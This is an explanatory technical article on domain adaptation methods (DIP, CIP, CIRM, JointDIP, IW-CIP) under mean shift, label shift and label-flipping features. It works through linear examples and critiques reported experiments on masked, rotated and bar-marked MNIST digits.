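The first term on the right is the shared displacement, which a mean shift can describe. The second comes from differences between classes and the third from differences within them. In the three-pixel example, when pixel 2 turns white and images do not vary within classes, the shared term is 0.25 out of 0.41, or 61%. Papers usually report only the total length.

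Papers also divide the displacement by different things. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) divides the average distance between two altered versions of the same image by the average distance between random images. *Environment-Invariant Subspace Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) divides the average displacement by the distance between two class means. The choice of divisor can change the result a lot. Suppose two class means are 1 apart and each of 100 features has a standard deviation of 0.2 within a class. Random images are then about 2.9 apart, so a displacement of length 2 becomes 2 when divided by the distance between class means, but about 0.7 when divided by the distance between random images.

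Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, to recognise faked faces. They altered colour, contrast, blur or sharpness inside or outside a central region of random size and shape. This moved an image's features by an average of 1.99 times the distance between the mean features of real and fake faces. The detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fake above a random real image, fell from 0.881 to 0.772.

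They infer from a ratio above 1 that the alteration severely disrupts class separation, but the ratio alone cannot show this, because a mean shift of any length leaves the distance between the classes unchanged. The fall in AUC is better evidence. If every image moved by the same vector, all the scores of a linear classifier would change by the same amount, so their order and the AUC would stay the same. The detector's final classifier was nonlinear, so this argument is not conclusive, but the fall still suggests that the displacement differed between images in ways that affected the AUC.

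In another test, Chen and colleagues lowered AUC from 0.98 to 0.734 by altering only the background, and to 0.817 by altering only the face.

Displacements can also be concentrated in some directions. Chen and colleagues trained a projection onto 64 dimensions on pairs of original and altered images whose projections had to stay close. In the projected features, the displacement was 0.66 times the distance between class means, and AUC fell only from 0.911 to 0.866. In the part the projection discarded, the displacement was 2.63 times that distance. They trained the projection on alterations of this kind, so these figures do not measure how it would handle very different ones.

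### Estimating the directions from pairs

Cao and colleagues also used pairs, but without retraining the extractor. They altered each image of a normal object with seven changes of brightness, contrast, colour or shading and five changes of background. They passed all versions through DINOv3, a frozen vision transformer, and subtracted the original features from the altered ones at every position. For each of the two groups, they kept the 16 directions in which the differences were largest. At test time, they reduced unusually large deviations in those directions.

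On two benchmarks of photographs taken under changed conditions, limiting the 16 directions per family raised the AUC from 84.1% to 87.6% and from 83.0% to 85.4%. Using the main directions of ordinary variation instead gave 86.1% and 85.0%, so the pairs helped, but not by much. Deleting the 16 directions per family was worse than limiting them, giving 86.5% and 83.6%, apparently because some evidence of defects lies in the same directions as the effects of lighting and background.

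In an experiment that bears more directly on mean shifts, Cao and colleagues gave the method four normal images from the new conditions and let it correct only the average at each position. AUC rose to 91.3% on the first benchmark and 90.4% on the second. Also allowing for variation among the four images added only 0.4 and 0.9 points, so correcting the average produced most of the gain. But four images can reveal variation in at most three directions, and because all four were normal, they could not show whether the features of defective objects had shifted differently.

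The features themselves seem to have lost little useful information. Cao and colleagues tested simpler detectors, which compare a test image with stored features of normal images, on four frozen networks. Where the change of conditions had lowered AUC by at least 5 points, they replaced the stored features with those of 16 normal images from the new conditions. This recovered a median of 93% to 99% of the lost AUC, depending on the network. The recovery does not imply a mean shift, since new stored features can account for any change in the normal images.

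### Missingness bias

A mask is usually meant to remove information, but it also adds something new to the image that can affect a network's predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting errors missingness bias. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When half of each image was blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Blacking out a quarter made most of the new predictions irrelevant to the photograph, and predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first.

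We can infer something about the features from these predictions because the final layer is linear. When the features move by Δ, the score of class c changes by w_c·Δ, where w_c contains the weights for that class. If the predictions for many different photographs shift towards "crossword puzzle", the displacements of their features must have something in common. Subtracting the shared part might restore some of the original predictions, but Jain and colleagues did not try this.

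Filling the patches with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour or random pixels gave similar results to black, and blurring them reduced the bias without removing it. The bias was also weaker for very large patches, which suggests that a grid of small holes causes more bias than a single block like those on the masked digits. Masking single regions can still affect predictions, however. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs, ResNet-50 often changed its predictions about the other objects.

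Vision transformers were less affected. A transformer can also leave out the tokens of the missing patches, which a convolutional network cannot do because it needs a complete image. With those tokens left out, the small transformer ViT-S mostly kept its original predictions or switched to related classes. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the pixels instead, the bias was larger but still clearly smaller than for ResNet-50. Painting masks on images falls into this intermediate case, so the same masked dataset may shift a transformer's features less than a convolutional network's.

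How stable a network is when pixels change depends on its training as well as its architecture. ResNet-50 became much more stable when Jain and colleagues retrained it on images with half the patches blacked out. Chen and Bühlmann's extractor was trained only on unmasked digits, so their masks probably changed its features more than they would have if it had been trained with random masks.

Speicher and colleagues varied the transformations in the pretraining images and found that this choice can matter as much for performance on a new task as the amount of training data or the architecture, and often more. Performance improved when the transformations matched those in the new task. But invariance can also do harm. If an extractor's features do not change when an image is turned upside down, they cannot be used to tell a 6 from a 9.

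## How do domain adaptation methods perform on masked and rotated digits?

The masked-digit experiments come from a study that Chen and Bühlmann released in 2020 and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021. Most of the study covers linear regression, because there they could prove when a method succeeds and how large its error is. They then used altered digits to test whether the proofs are still a useful guide when the features come from a neural network and the shift comes from changes to pixels.

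### The linear model

Every environment follows the same structural causal model:

X = BX + bY + a_X + ε_X

Y = ωᵀX + a_Y + ε_Y

X is a vector of d features, and Y is the label, a number to predict. The matrix B describes how the features affect each other, b how the label affects the features, and ω how the features affect the label. B, b, ω and the distribution of the noise terms ε_X and ε_Y are the same in every environment. Only the interventions a_X and a_Y differ. Prediction is anticausal if ω = 0 and causal if b = 0.

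In the anticausal case, the first equation gives X = H(bY + a_X + ε_X), where H is the inverse of I − B. Changing a_X therefore moves the features of every example by the same vector, which is a mean shift. Changing a_Y raises or lowers all the labels, which is this model's version of label shift.

### Domain invariant projection

DIP chooses weights β and an intercept β₀ as follows:

minimize E_source[(Y − βᵀX − β₀)²]

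subject to E_source[βᵀX] = E_target[βᵀX]

The first line is ordinary least squares on the source data. The second requires the weighted sum of the features to have the same average in both environments, which a method can check without target labels. With finite data, the method replaces this constraint with a penalty. It adds λ times the squared difference between the two averages to the squared error, so a larger λ forces a closer match.

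The main theorem about DIP assumes anticausal prediction, a mean shift in the features and no label shift. It gives exact target risks, which are easiest to read when the noise in each feature is independent and has the same variance. Let σ² be the variance of ε_Y, let σ²/ρ be the noise variance of each feature, let Δ be the difference between the source and target values of a_X, and let u be the direction of Δ (scaled to length 1). The target risks are then:

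- best possible linear rule: σ² / (1 + ρ‖b‖²)
- source-only baseline: the same, plus (ρbᵀΔ)² / (1 + ρ‖b‖²)²
- DIP: σ² / (1 + ρ‖b‖² − ρ(uᵀb)²)

The baseline's risk grows with the square of the displacement. DIP's risk depends only on the direction of the displacement, because DIP discards the information the features carry about Y in that one direction. If the direction is random and there are many features, DIP loses little information, and the denominator of its risk changes by a term of order 1/d.

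The anticausal example with three features, where DIP cut the target risk from 2.600 to 0.086, shows how this works. The first two features equal Y plus noise, and the third is only noise. The intervention adds 1 to all three in the source and subtracts 1 from all three in the target. The source-only rule puts a weight of 2/5 on each of the first two features, so its predictions are 1.6 too low in the target, which adds 2.56 to its risk. DIP uses the weights 2/7, 2/7 and −4/7. The third feature contains no information about Y, but it moves by the same amount as the others, so subtracting it cancels the shift, although it also adds some noise to the predictions.

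Subtracting each environment's average from its features would be simpler than DIP and work even better here. This removes the mean shift without giving up a direction in feature space, and under the theorem's assumptions it reaches the best possible risk, 0.040. DIP is therefore more cautious than a pure mean shift requires. In the extreme case of a single feature, DIP would have to give that feature zero weight.

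Under the same assumptions, DIP's source risk equals its target risk, and researchers can measure only the source risk. With several source environments, they can therefore run DIP on each and prefer those with the lowest source risk. Chen and Bühlmann use a weighted version, which averages the predictions and gives source m a weight proportional to exp(−ηs_m), where s_m is the source risk and η is a constant.

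### Where DIP goes wrong

In the causal example, Y is the sum of the first two features plus noise. Each feature falls by 2 between source and target, so the average label falls from 2 to −2. DIP's constraint keeps the average prediction at 2, so its predictions are 4 too high on average, which accounts for 16 of its target risk of 16.333. This error can't be detected from the source risk, which is only 0.333.

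Even when prediction is anticausal, DIP can fail if it is free to transform the features. Chen and Bühlmann constructed a version of DIP that first takes the absolute value of each feature. In the anticausal example, source features are mostly near 1 and target features mostly near −1, so their absolute values match almost perfectly. But a higher Y raises the absolute value in the source and lowers it in the target. This version has a source risk of 0.044 but a target risk of 0.667, more than three times the risk of always predicting zero. A neural network that learns its own features could find such a transformation by accident. Keeping the feature extractor fixed, as in the digit experiments, reduces this danger.

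The third failure comes from label shift. In another anticausal example, one feature equals Y plus noise and the other equals −Y plus noise. The intervention lowers both features and Y by 2 between source and target. The drop in Y raises the second feature by as much as the intervention lowers it, so its average does not change. DIP puts all its weight on that feature and keeps predicting an average of 1 when the true average is now −1. Its target risk is 4.066, compared with 0.200 for the source-only baseline. In general, a change of δ in the average label adds δ² to DIP's target risk.

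The three-pixel images from the previous section show the same failure with a mask. When every target image has pixel 2 painted white and the classes stay balanced, DIP has to give pixel 2 zero weight. It classifies by pixel 3 alone and gets about 0.13% of target images wrong.

Now let 90% of the target images belong to class A, which tends to be dark in pixel 3. The average of pixel 2 still rises from 0.5 to 1, but the average of pixel 3 now falls from 0.5 to 0.26. This fall comes from the class shares alone, but DIP treats it as part of the shift. To match the averages, its weights w₂ and w₃ have to satisfy

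0.5w₂ − 0.24w₃ = 0

so they must be in the ratio 0.48 to 1. With the feature 0.48x₂ + x₃, the midpoint between the two source classes is 0.74, and the average class A image in the target is at 0.68. That is only 0.06 from the boundary, so DIP mislabels about 27% of A images, just as subtracting the average feature did.

### CIP and CIRM

With label shift, the target features alone may not determine the labels. Suppose X = 2Y + a_X + noise and the average of X in the target is 3. The average label could be 1.5 with a_X = 0, 1 with a_X = 1, or 0 with a_X = 3, and a method cannot tell which from unlabelled data alone. It needs something that did not change, so Chen and Bühlmann assume there are conditionally invariant components, which are features whose distribution within each class is the same in all environments.

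CIP finds them by comparing several labelled sources. It chooses a single set of weights that

minimizes the average squared error over the M source environments

subject to E_m[βᵀX | Y] being the same for every source m

This constraint compares averages among examples with the same label, so changes in label frequency do not affect it. CIP uses no target data. Its weakness is that it discards every direction in which the sources differ, up to M − 1 of them, while DIP discards only one.

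CIRM tries to get the benefits of both. It works in three steps:

1. Run CIP and use its weighted sum P = β_CIPᵀX as a stand-in for the label, which it can compute in the target as well.
2. Work out how strongly each feature varies with the label, relative to P: ϑ = Cov(X, Y) / Cov(P, Y), using source data.
3. Minimize the squared error on one source, subject to E_source[βᵀ(X − Pϑ)] = E_target[βᵀ(X − Pϑ)].

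CIRM uses DIP's constraint but subtracts Pϑ from the features. When the average label rises by 1, the averages of X and Pϑ both rise by Hb, so the subtraction cancels the label shift. CIRM then matches the remaining displacement, which the intervention on X caused.

The guarantee for CIP and CIRM requires at least two sources. The interventions on X must leave at least one direction of the feature space unaffected, and the target's intervention must be a combination of the differences between the sources. If D is the denominator in DIP's risk formula above, CIRM's target risk is σ²/D + δ²/D². Label shift therefore still increases CIRM's risk, but by less than it increases DIP's. In the three-feature example, where D = 7/3, a change of 2 in the average label adds about 0.73 to CIRM's risk and 4 to DIP's.

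In the three-pixel example, suppose there is a second source in which pixel 2 is always black. CIP then has to ignore pixel 2, since its average within each class differs between the sources, and CIRM arrives at the same rule. The table gives the share of target images that each method gets wrong, with the baseline and DIP trained on the unaltered source:

| Share of class A in the target | Source-only | DIP | CIP and CIRM |
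|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 10% | 25% | 0.13% |

DIP does far better than the baseline when the classes stay balanced and clearly worse when they don't. The baseline mislabels nearly all B images in both targets, but the unbalanced target has few of them.

### The guarantees in simulations

Chen and Bühlmann checked these results on data from randomly generated linear models, repeating each comparison 100 times:

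| Setting | Comparison | Times the first method won |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal, no label shift | Weighted DIP with 8 sources against DIP with 1 | 89 |
| Causal, no label shift | DIP against source-only | 0 |
| Anticausal, label shift, invariant components exist | CIRM against all sources pooled | about 95 |
| The same without invariant components | CIRM against all sources pooled | 64 |
| Mixed causal and anticausal, label shift | CIRM against all sources pooled | 64 |
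| The same, with the causes of Y known | Adapted CIRM against all sources pooled | 96 |

The adapted version first predicts Y and the other features from the known causes of Y, then applies CIRM to the residuals, which makes the problem anticausal again. This requires knowing which features are causes of Y. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (2022) describes the general mixed case as still open and constructs other invariant transformations to address it.

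Wu and colleagues ran similar simulations for classification, replacing the squared error with the share of wrong labels and having DIP match whole distributions instead of averages. With only a mean shift, the source-only classifier labeled 56.1% of target examples correctly, compared with 87.6% for DIP and 89.0% for a classifier trained on target labels. When the share of one class also fell from 50% to 10% in the target, accuracy was only 62.0% for DIP and 75.7% for CIP. A version of CIP that estimates the new class shares and reweights the source accordingly reached 90.4%, and the same correction raised DIP to 92.1%.

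The reweighted CIP seems to have done little more than guess the common class. A classifier that always chose that class would get 90% on this target and 50% on the balanced sources, and the reweighted CIP scored 90.4% and 50.3%. The corrected DIP scored 71.1% on its source, so it probably made more use of the features.

### The digit experiments

For the digits, Chen and Bühlmann refitted only the last layer of the small pretrained network described earlier. They replaced the squared error with the usual classification loss and coded each label as ten values, each zero or one. They trained every method for 100 passes over the data. For each experiment, they drew a random 20% of each altered dataset, which is 12,000 images if none have been discarded. They repeated each experiment ten times with new draws.

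The methods are compared with three reference points. The first is the original network without refitting. The second is the source-only baseline, refitted on one source or on all sources pooled. The third is a last layer fitted to labelled target images, which indicates how much accuracy the fixed features allow.

They ran five kinds of experiment:

- **One mask in the source and another in the target.** The class shares stay the same.
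- **Eleven source masks and a twelfth in the target.** The target also loses 80% of its 3s, 4s, 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s.
- **Rotated digits with one source.** The source angle is 10 or 30 degrees, the target angle is 45 degrees, and the class shares stay the same.
- **Rotated digits with four sources.** The target loses the same digits as in the second experiment.
- **Randomly translated digits.** Each source image moves horizontally by a random distance of up to 20% of its width, and each target image moves vertically by up to 20% of its height.

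### Choosing the penalty

Normally, one would choose λ for DIP and CIRM by measuring accuracy on labelled target examples. Since the methods cannot use target labels, Chen and Bühlmann tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁴ and chose the largest λ for which source accuracy was no more than 1% below the source-only baseline's. With several sources, they applied this rule to the source with the largest weight. They set CIP's penalty to 0.1, based on its source risk.

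The reasoning is that matching should be as strict as possible until it begins to discard useful information. When DIP's assumptions hold, its source risk equals its target risk under exact matching, so source accuracy is a sensible guide. But the rule can be too cautious. Some of the paper's regression simulations used a similar rule, which keeps the source risk below both r + 0.01 and 2r, where r is the baseline's source risk. In the anticausal example, r is 0.040, so the limit is 0.05, and exact matching exceeds it with a source risk of 0.086. Among powers of ten, the rule would select λ = 0.01, with a target risk of about 1.10. This is better than the baseline's 2.600 but much worse than the 0.086 that exact matching achieves.

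The rule can also be too lenient. The version of DIP with absolute values has a source risk of 0.044 under exact matching, so it would pass, even though its target risk is 0.667. A method can lose little source accuracy and still match the wrong features. A different rule could therefore have given DIP larger or smaller gains on the digits.

### Results on masked digits

Chen and Bühlmann present the target accuracies as boxplots over the ten repetitions and describe the comparisons in words. These are the ones they report against a last layer refitted on source data:

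| Alteration | Sources | Label shift | Did better | Did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1 | No | DIP, DIP-MMD | |
| Mask | 11 | Yes | CIRM, CIRM-MMD | DIP, DIP-MMD |
| Rotation | 1 | No | DIP-MMD | |
| Rotation | 4 | Yes | CIP, CIP-MMD, CIRM, CIRM-MMD | DIP, DIP-MMD |
| Random translation | 1 | No | DIP-MMD | |

With several sources, DIP and CIRM here are the weighted versions. "MMD" marks a version that matches whole distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy.

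With one mask in each environment and no label shift, both versions of DIP also beat the original network. Matching averages was enough for an improvement, even though a mask does not cause an exact mean shift. This fits the earlier calculation for a linear extractor, where a mask moves every image's features by the same amount, plus an amount that depends on the pen strokes beneath the mask. If the shift in this experiment came mostly from the amount shared by all images, matching averages would remove most of it.

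When digits were discarded from the target, DIP lost its advantage, and every version of it did worse than pooling the eleven sources. Both versions of CIRM beat the pooled baseline and the original network. The three-pixel example suggests that DIP did worse because 7s became nearly twice as common and 3s less than half as common. This change moves the average target features towards those of the 7s, and DIP counteracts that movement along with the effect of the mask.

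CIRM's success is a little surprising, because the digits violate its assumptions in several ways. Its guarantee covers a label that shifts by a constant, as *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* also points out, but discarding digits changes the variance of the labels as well as their mean. For example, the label for "is this a 3?", coded as 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.09 in the source and about 0.04 in the target.

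There may also be few invariant components. With a pure mean shift, eleven sources rule out at most ten directions. If each mask moves the ten classes by different amounts, there can be ten times as many directions to avoid, and a small network may not have enough features left. Because CIP enforces its constraint only through a penalty, it can still favour features that change little, which may have been enough here. The simulations without invariant components suggest something similar, since CIRM still won 64 times out of 100.

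### Rotated digits and matching with MMD

Rotation is a harder test for methods that match averages. The earlier calculation showed that, even with a linear extractor, a rotation moves each image's features by an amount that depends on the image, with no constant part. It changes the spread of the features as well as their average, and can change the shape of their distribution.

If Z and Z′ are two independent scores from the source and Z̃ and Z̃′ are two from the target, the squared MMD is

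E[k(Z, Z′)] + E[k(Z̃, Z̃′)] − 2E[k(Z, Z̃)], with k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)² / 2s²)

The function k falls from 1 toward 0 as two scores get farther apart, and s sets the distance scale. The MMD is positive if scores are more similar within each environment than between environments. Suppose the scores in both environments are normally distributed with mean zero, but the standard deviation is 1 in the source and 2 in the target. Mean matching detects no difference because the means are equal. With s = 1, the squared MMD is 0.577 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.408, or about 0.09.

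In the linear simulations, when the intervention changed only the variance of the features' noise, DIP with mean matching had the same risk as the source-only baseline, while DIP-MMD did better. Chen and Bühlmann also report that DIP-MMD outperformed the source-only baseline on rotated digits without label shift, but they do not report how DIP with mean matching compared with that baseline. The methods were less accurate when the source angle was 10 degrees than when it was 30, as expected given the larger gap from the target angle of 45 degrees.

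When the gap between domains is very small, adaptation may improve accuracy by almost nothing. Wu and colleagues trained a source-only classifier on images rotated by 45 degrees to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. It was still 96.9% accurate on images rotated by 60 degrees, so no adaptation method could have added more than about three percentage points.

The list of methods for the masked digits describes DIP-MMD as an "oracle" that uses the target labels, but this is probably a slip. If DIP-MMD did use them, its advantage would be meaningless as a test of unsupervised adaptation. Its formula contains source labels, source features and target features, but no target labels, and according to the experiment's description, the methods do not observe any. The general definition of DIP in Wu and colleagues also uses only unlabelled target data. The word "oracle" correctly describes the classifier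 trained on labelled target images, three entries earlier in the same list. Chen and Bühlmann's instructions for running their code give the names of the scripts for the digit experiments but not which labels they use, so settling the question would require inspecting the scripts.

When 80% of the images of six digits were also removed from the target, the results largely matched those for the masked digits, with DIP doing worse than pooling the sources and CIP and CIRM doing better. But only CIP and CIP-MMD are reported to have also beaten the original network. In theory, CIRM has an advantage over CIP when there are many sources and features, because CIRM discards fewer directions. That advantage should be smaller with only four sources.

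The angles in this experiment also need checking. The paper gives the rotation of source m as 15m − 30 degrees clockwise, for m from 1 to 4, and the target's as 30 degrees. By that formula, the fourth source has the same rotation as the target and differs from it only in class shares, so the experiment is mostly a test of label shift. If m instead starts at 0, as is usual in Python, the sources are at −30, −15, 0 and 15 degrees, and the target is 15 degrees beyond the last of them. The experiment then tests the change in rotation and the label shift together.

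### Why random translation is difficult

On randomly translated digits, DIP-MMD again beat the source-only baseline but barely improved on the original network. Chen and Bühlmann suggest this is because the intervention varies from image to image instead of being fixed for each environment.

To see the difficulty in a rough linear model, suppose moving a digit sideways by t changes its features by th, and moving it up by t changes them by tv, where h and v are fixed vectors. Because t is equally likely to be positive or negative, the average features do not change in either environment, so mean matching has nothing to correct. The classifier's score gains noise of size tβᵀh in the source and tβᵀv in the target. The two distributions match whenever βᵀh and βᵀv are equal in magnitude, even if both are large.

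Training on the source then tends to make both small, since noise in the score causes errors there. This may be how DIP-MMD improved on the baseline, which is trained to tolerate sideways movement but not vertical movement. But avoiding both directions discards any information they carry about the digit, and the last layer cannot create new features to replace it. Real translations also affect the features less regularly than this explanation assumes. The original network may already have tolerated some movement, since some of the images in both environments move very little.

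### How much support the digits give to the theory

Chen and Bühlmann conclude that the methods perform on altered digits as their theorems predict, although the linear model is not valid there and several assumptions probably fail. They are right about the broad ranking. DIP (in its MMD version for rotations) beat the source-only baseline when the class shares stayed the same. When the shares changed, DIP did worse than the pooled baseline, but CIRM did not. This reversal is the more convincing result because it appeared with both masks and rotations and the theory explains why it should happen.

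The reversal is weaker evidence that a mean shift approximates how the pixel changes affected the features, and it doesn't measure how accurate the linear approximation is. The three-pixel example produces the same reversal with a mask that moves one class by 0.1 and the other by 0.9. Any method that matches overall distributions is at risk when the class shares change, whether the model is linear or not. The results therefore support the practical advice to use DIP for anticausal problems without label shift, and CIRM when there is label shift and several sources are available.

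The ten repetitions also use a new sample of images each time but keep the same masks and pretrained network, so we can't tell from them whether the ranking would hold for masks in other positions or for another network. The network had already been trained on clean, labelled versions of the same 60,000 images used to make the altered datasets, so its features may separate these digits better than they would separate new ones. This would help every method, so it matters more for the accuracies than for the ranking.

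The theory makes predictions more precise than a ranking of methods, and the same experiments could test them. For example, without label shift, DIP's risk should be the same in the source and the target. This result assumes squared error and exact matching, so source and target accuracy on the digits should agree only roughly, but a large gap would suggest that the masks did more than shift the mean. Measuring the shared part of the displacement, as defined in the previous section, would test this more directly. The ranking cannot replace either check. It also did not carry over to product reviews, where the shift was unknown and the adaptation methods mostly failed to beat the pooled baseline.

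## What happens when the altered pixels are correlated with the label?

In the digit experiments so far, the alteration did not depend on the digit shown. If the alteration depends on the label, matching source and target features can produce a classifier that misclassifies most target images, even when each class makes up the same share of the source and the target.

Suppose an experimenter paints a white bar on 90% of the source images with label 1 and 10% of those with label 0, then reverses the percentages in the target. If the two labels are equally common in both environments, half the images in each have a bar. A feature that detects the bar then has the same distribution in source and target, and it predicts 90% of the source labels correctly, so it scores well on both parts of DIP's objective. But a classifier that relies only on this feature gets 90% of the target images wrong.

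### Label-flipping features

Wu and colleagues call a feature label-flipping if its correlation with the label has opposite signs in source and target. With several classes, this only has to hold for one of them. A feature f(X) is label-flipping if, for some class y,

ρ_source(f(X), 1{Y = y}) × ρ_target(f(X), 1{Y = y}) < 0

Here ρ is the correlation, and 1{Y = y} equals 1 for images of class y and 0 for all others. For the white bar, ρ is 0.8 in the source and −0.8 in the target.

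The reversal is hardest to detect when the two classes are equally common. If a fraction q of the images in each environment has label 1, the proportion of images with a bar differs between the environments by 0.8(2q − 1). This difference is zero when q is 50%. When q is 70%, it is 0.32, and matching would discourage using the bar.

A small example, similar to one in Wu and colleagues' appendix, shows how the methods handle such a feature. Suppose images have three features, called stroke, bar and slant, and two equally common labels. Each feature equals its class average plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. These are the averages for label 1, and those for label 0 have the opposite sign:

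| Feature | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bar | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Slant | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

CIP uses both sources, and the other methods train their classifier on the first. The best linear rule under each method has these error rates:

| Method | Error in the first source | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 0.4% | 61% |
| DIP, matching averages | 0.4% | 61% |
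| DIP, matching whole distributions | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| CIP | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| JointDIP (explained below) | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Matching averages has no effect here, because every feature averages zero in both environments. Matching whole distributions makes things worse, because it leads DIP to use the bar alone. A weighted sum that includes the bar can match across environments only if the contributions of stroke and slant to the class averages cancel out, so the choice is between the bar alone and the other two features together. The bar alone has the lower source error, 2.3% against 3.6%.

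CIP avoids the bar because the bar's class averages differ between the two sources. It avoids the slant for the same reason, although the slant would have helped predict the label in the target.

### JointDIP

JointDIP is Wu and colleagues' attempt to keep features like the slant without picking up the bar. It uses the features found by CIP as a substitute for the missing target labels:

1. Run CIP on several labelled sources to get features φ_inv(X) that should be conditionally invariant.
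2. Take one source, and choose new features φ(X) and a classifier that minimize the source error, subject to the pair (φ(X), φ_inv(X)) having the same joint distribution in source and target.

In the example, φ_inv is the stroke. Images with a high stroke value tend to have a high bar value in the source and a low one in the target, so the average product of the two features is 2 in the source and −2 in the target. Measuring this average takes no labels. JointDIP rules out the bar because the joint distribution of stroke and bar differs between source and target. The joint distribution of stroke and slant matches, so JointDIP uses those two features together.

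JointDIP improves on DIP only if it compares whole distributions, because the averages of two features contain no information about how they vary together. With mean matching, JointDIP is essentially the same as DIP.

Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a model in which an image's features are a fixed vector for its class plus noise. The noise has the same distribution in source and target, all classes are equally common, and JointDIP uses linear features and matches exactly. If φ_inv is linear and really is conditionally invariant, and its average differs between every pair of classes, then JointDIP's features are conditionally invariant. If φ also has at least as many dimensions as φ_inv, JointDIP's target risk is no higher than that of the best classifier built on φ_inv alone.

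If φ_inv is nonlinear, guaranteeing invariance requires a stronger condition on how the averages of its powers differ between classes. For example, the square of the stroke feature is conditionally invariant, but it would fail this condition because it averages 2 for both labels and so cannot help tell them apart.

### Importance-weighted CIP

JointDIP assumes that the class shares stay the same. Importance-weighted CIP (IW-CIP) is designed for cases where they change as well. If CIP has found conditionally invariant features, any remaining difference in them between source and target must come from the class shares, which a method can then estimate:

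1. Run CIP to get a classifier h.
2. In a labelled source, measure C_ij, the proportion of images that have label j and that h assigns to class i. In the target, measure μ_i, the proportion that h assigns to class i. Solve μ_i = Σ_j C_ij w_j for the weights w_j. Each weight is the target share of class j divided by its source share.
3. Run CIP again, multiplying each source error by the weight for its label.

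Suppose h is right on 90% of the images in each of two classes, and the source is balanced. If h assigns 63.3% of target images to class 1, the solution is w₁ = 1.33 and w₀ = 0.67, so class 1 makes up two thirds of the target, rather than the 63.3% we would get by counting predictions.

The equation requires h to make the same kinds of mistakes within each class in both environments. It also needs h to be reasonably accurate, since random guesses contain no information about the class shares. Wu and colleagues' bound adds up the possible problems:

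target risk ≤ weighted source risk + error in the weights + deviation from conditional invariance

The last term compares how often a classifier would assign the features of one class to any given class in the source and in the target, and takes the largest difference. CIP can reduce this difference between the sources, but it can't check the target without target labels. For linear features, the theory requires at least roughly as many sources as dimensions that the interventions affect.

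In a simulation where the interventions moved five of ten features, CIP's target accuracy rose from 50.6% with two sources to 78.6% with seven. With a two-layer network instead of the linear model, accuracy was only 63.8% with eight sources, and it took 32 sources to reach 78.4%.

The same weights can also correct DIP and JointDIP, which gives IW-DIP and IW-JointDIP.

### Rotated digits with a white bar

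Wu and colleagues tested these methods on MNIST, labeling the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1. They made five sources, each from 20% of the training images, and used all 10,000 test images for the target. They rotated each environment 15 degrees further than the one before. The formula in the paper puts the last source at 45 degrees and the target at 60, but the angles listed in an appendix imply 30 and 45. In both versions, the target is rotated 15 degrees further than the last source. Methods that need a single source use the last one.

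Two further changes, used separately and together, produce four variants:

- **Label shift.** They removed half of the target images with label 0, which raises the share of label 1 to about two thirds.
- **White bar.** They painted a bar of 6 by 16 pixels in the bottom-left corner of 90% of label-1 images and 10% of label-0 images in the first, third and fifth sources. In the second and fourth sources and the target, they reversed these percentages.

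One sentence in the paper describes variant II as both having and lacking label-flipping features. The table of results settles the matter, since it lists variant II as rotation plus label shift, with no bar. Each cell below gives source accuracy, then target accuracy, in percent:

| Method | I: rotation only | II: label shift | III: white bar | IV: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, last source | 99.9 / 96.9 | 99.9 / 96.9 | 100.0 / 87.8 | 100.0 / 86.8 |
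| Source-only, all sources | 99.5 / 94.6 | 99.5 / 94.6 | 99.4 / 88.7 | 99.6 / 89.1 |
| DIP | 100.0 / 97.5 | 99.9 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 91.0 | 100.0 / 90.1 |
| CIP | 99.6 / 94.9 | 99.6 / 94.9 | 99.4 / 89.1 | 99.1 / 90.0 |
| IW-CIP | 99.7 / 94.8 | 99.2 / 94.9 | 99.6 / 89.8 | 99.4 / 90.1 |
| IW-DIP | 99.9 / 97.3 | 99.8 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 92.6 | 100.0 / 90.9 |
| JointDIP | 99.9 / 97.3 | 99.9 / 96.9 | 99.9 / 93.5 | 99.7 / 91.5 |
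| IW-JointDIP | 99.6 / 97.2 | 99.5 / 96.5 | 99.9 / 93.1 | 99.6 / 93.4 |

Unlike Chen and Bühlmann, Wu and colleagues appear to have trained every layer of their small convolutional network. They don't describe any layer as frozen, and they apply their penalties to the last layer. The network could therefore learn new features in response to a penalty, so these results are only indirect evidence about adaptation on pretrained features.

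Label shift alone made little difference. When a digit's shape almost determines its label, raising one class's share from a half to two thirds changes few predictions.

The bar did more damage, but DIP did not collapse as it did in the three-feature example. It still beat the source-only baseline, 91.0% to 87.8%. One reason is that shape predicts nearly all the source labels, while the bar predicts only 90%, so a network that learns shape gains less from the bar.

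Another reason is that Wu and colleagues tuned the penalties using labels for 10% of the target images, or about 1,000 labels in variant III. When they raised DIP's penalty to 10 or 100, the network could learn to rely on the bar. They did not see this problem with JointDIP. Someone without target labels might choose one of those harmful penalties.

DIP's accuracy did collapse on simulated linear data with label-flipping features, from 93.5% in the source to 34.5% in the target. CIP reached 81.8% in the target and JointDIP reached 85.4%. A version of DIP that matched whole distributions averaged 63.3%, with a standard deviation of about 32 points over ten runs, probably because it used the label-flipping features in some runs and avoided them in others.

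JointDIP beat DIP by 2.5 points on the white-bar digits, which is more than the variation between runs would explain. But some of that lead may come from tuning, because JointDIP has two penalties and was tuned over 25 combinations of settings, while DIP was tuned over five settings. IW-DIP was also tuned over 25 combinations, and it beat DIP by 1.6 points in variant III, even though there was no label shift to correct.

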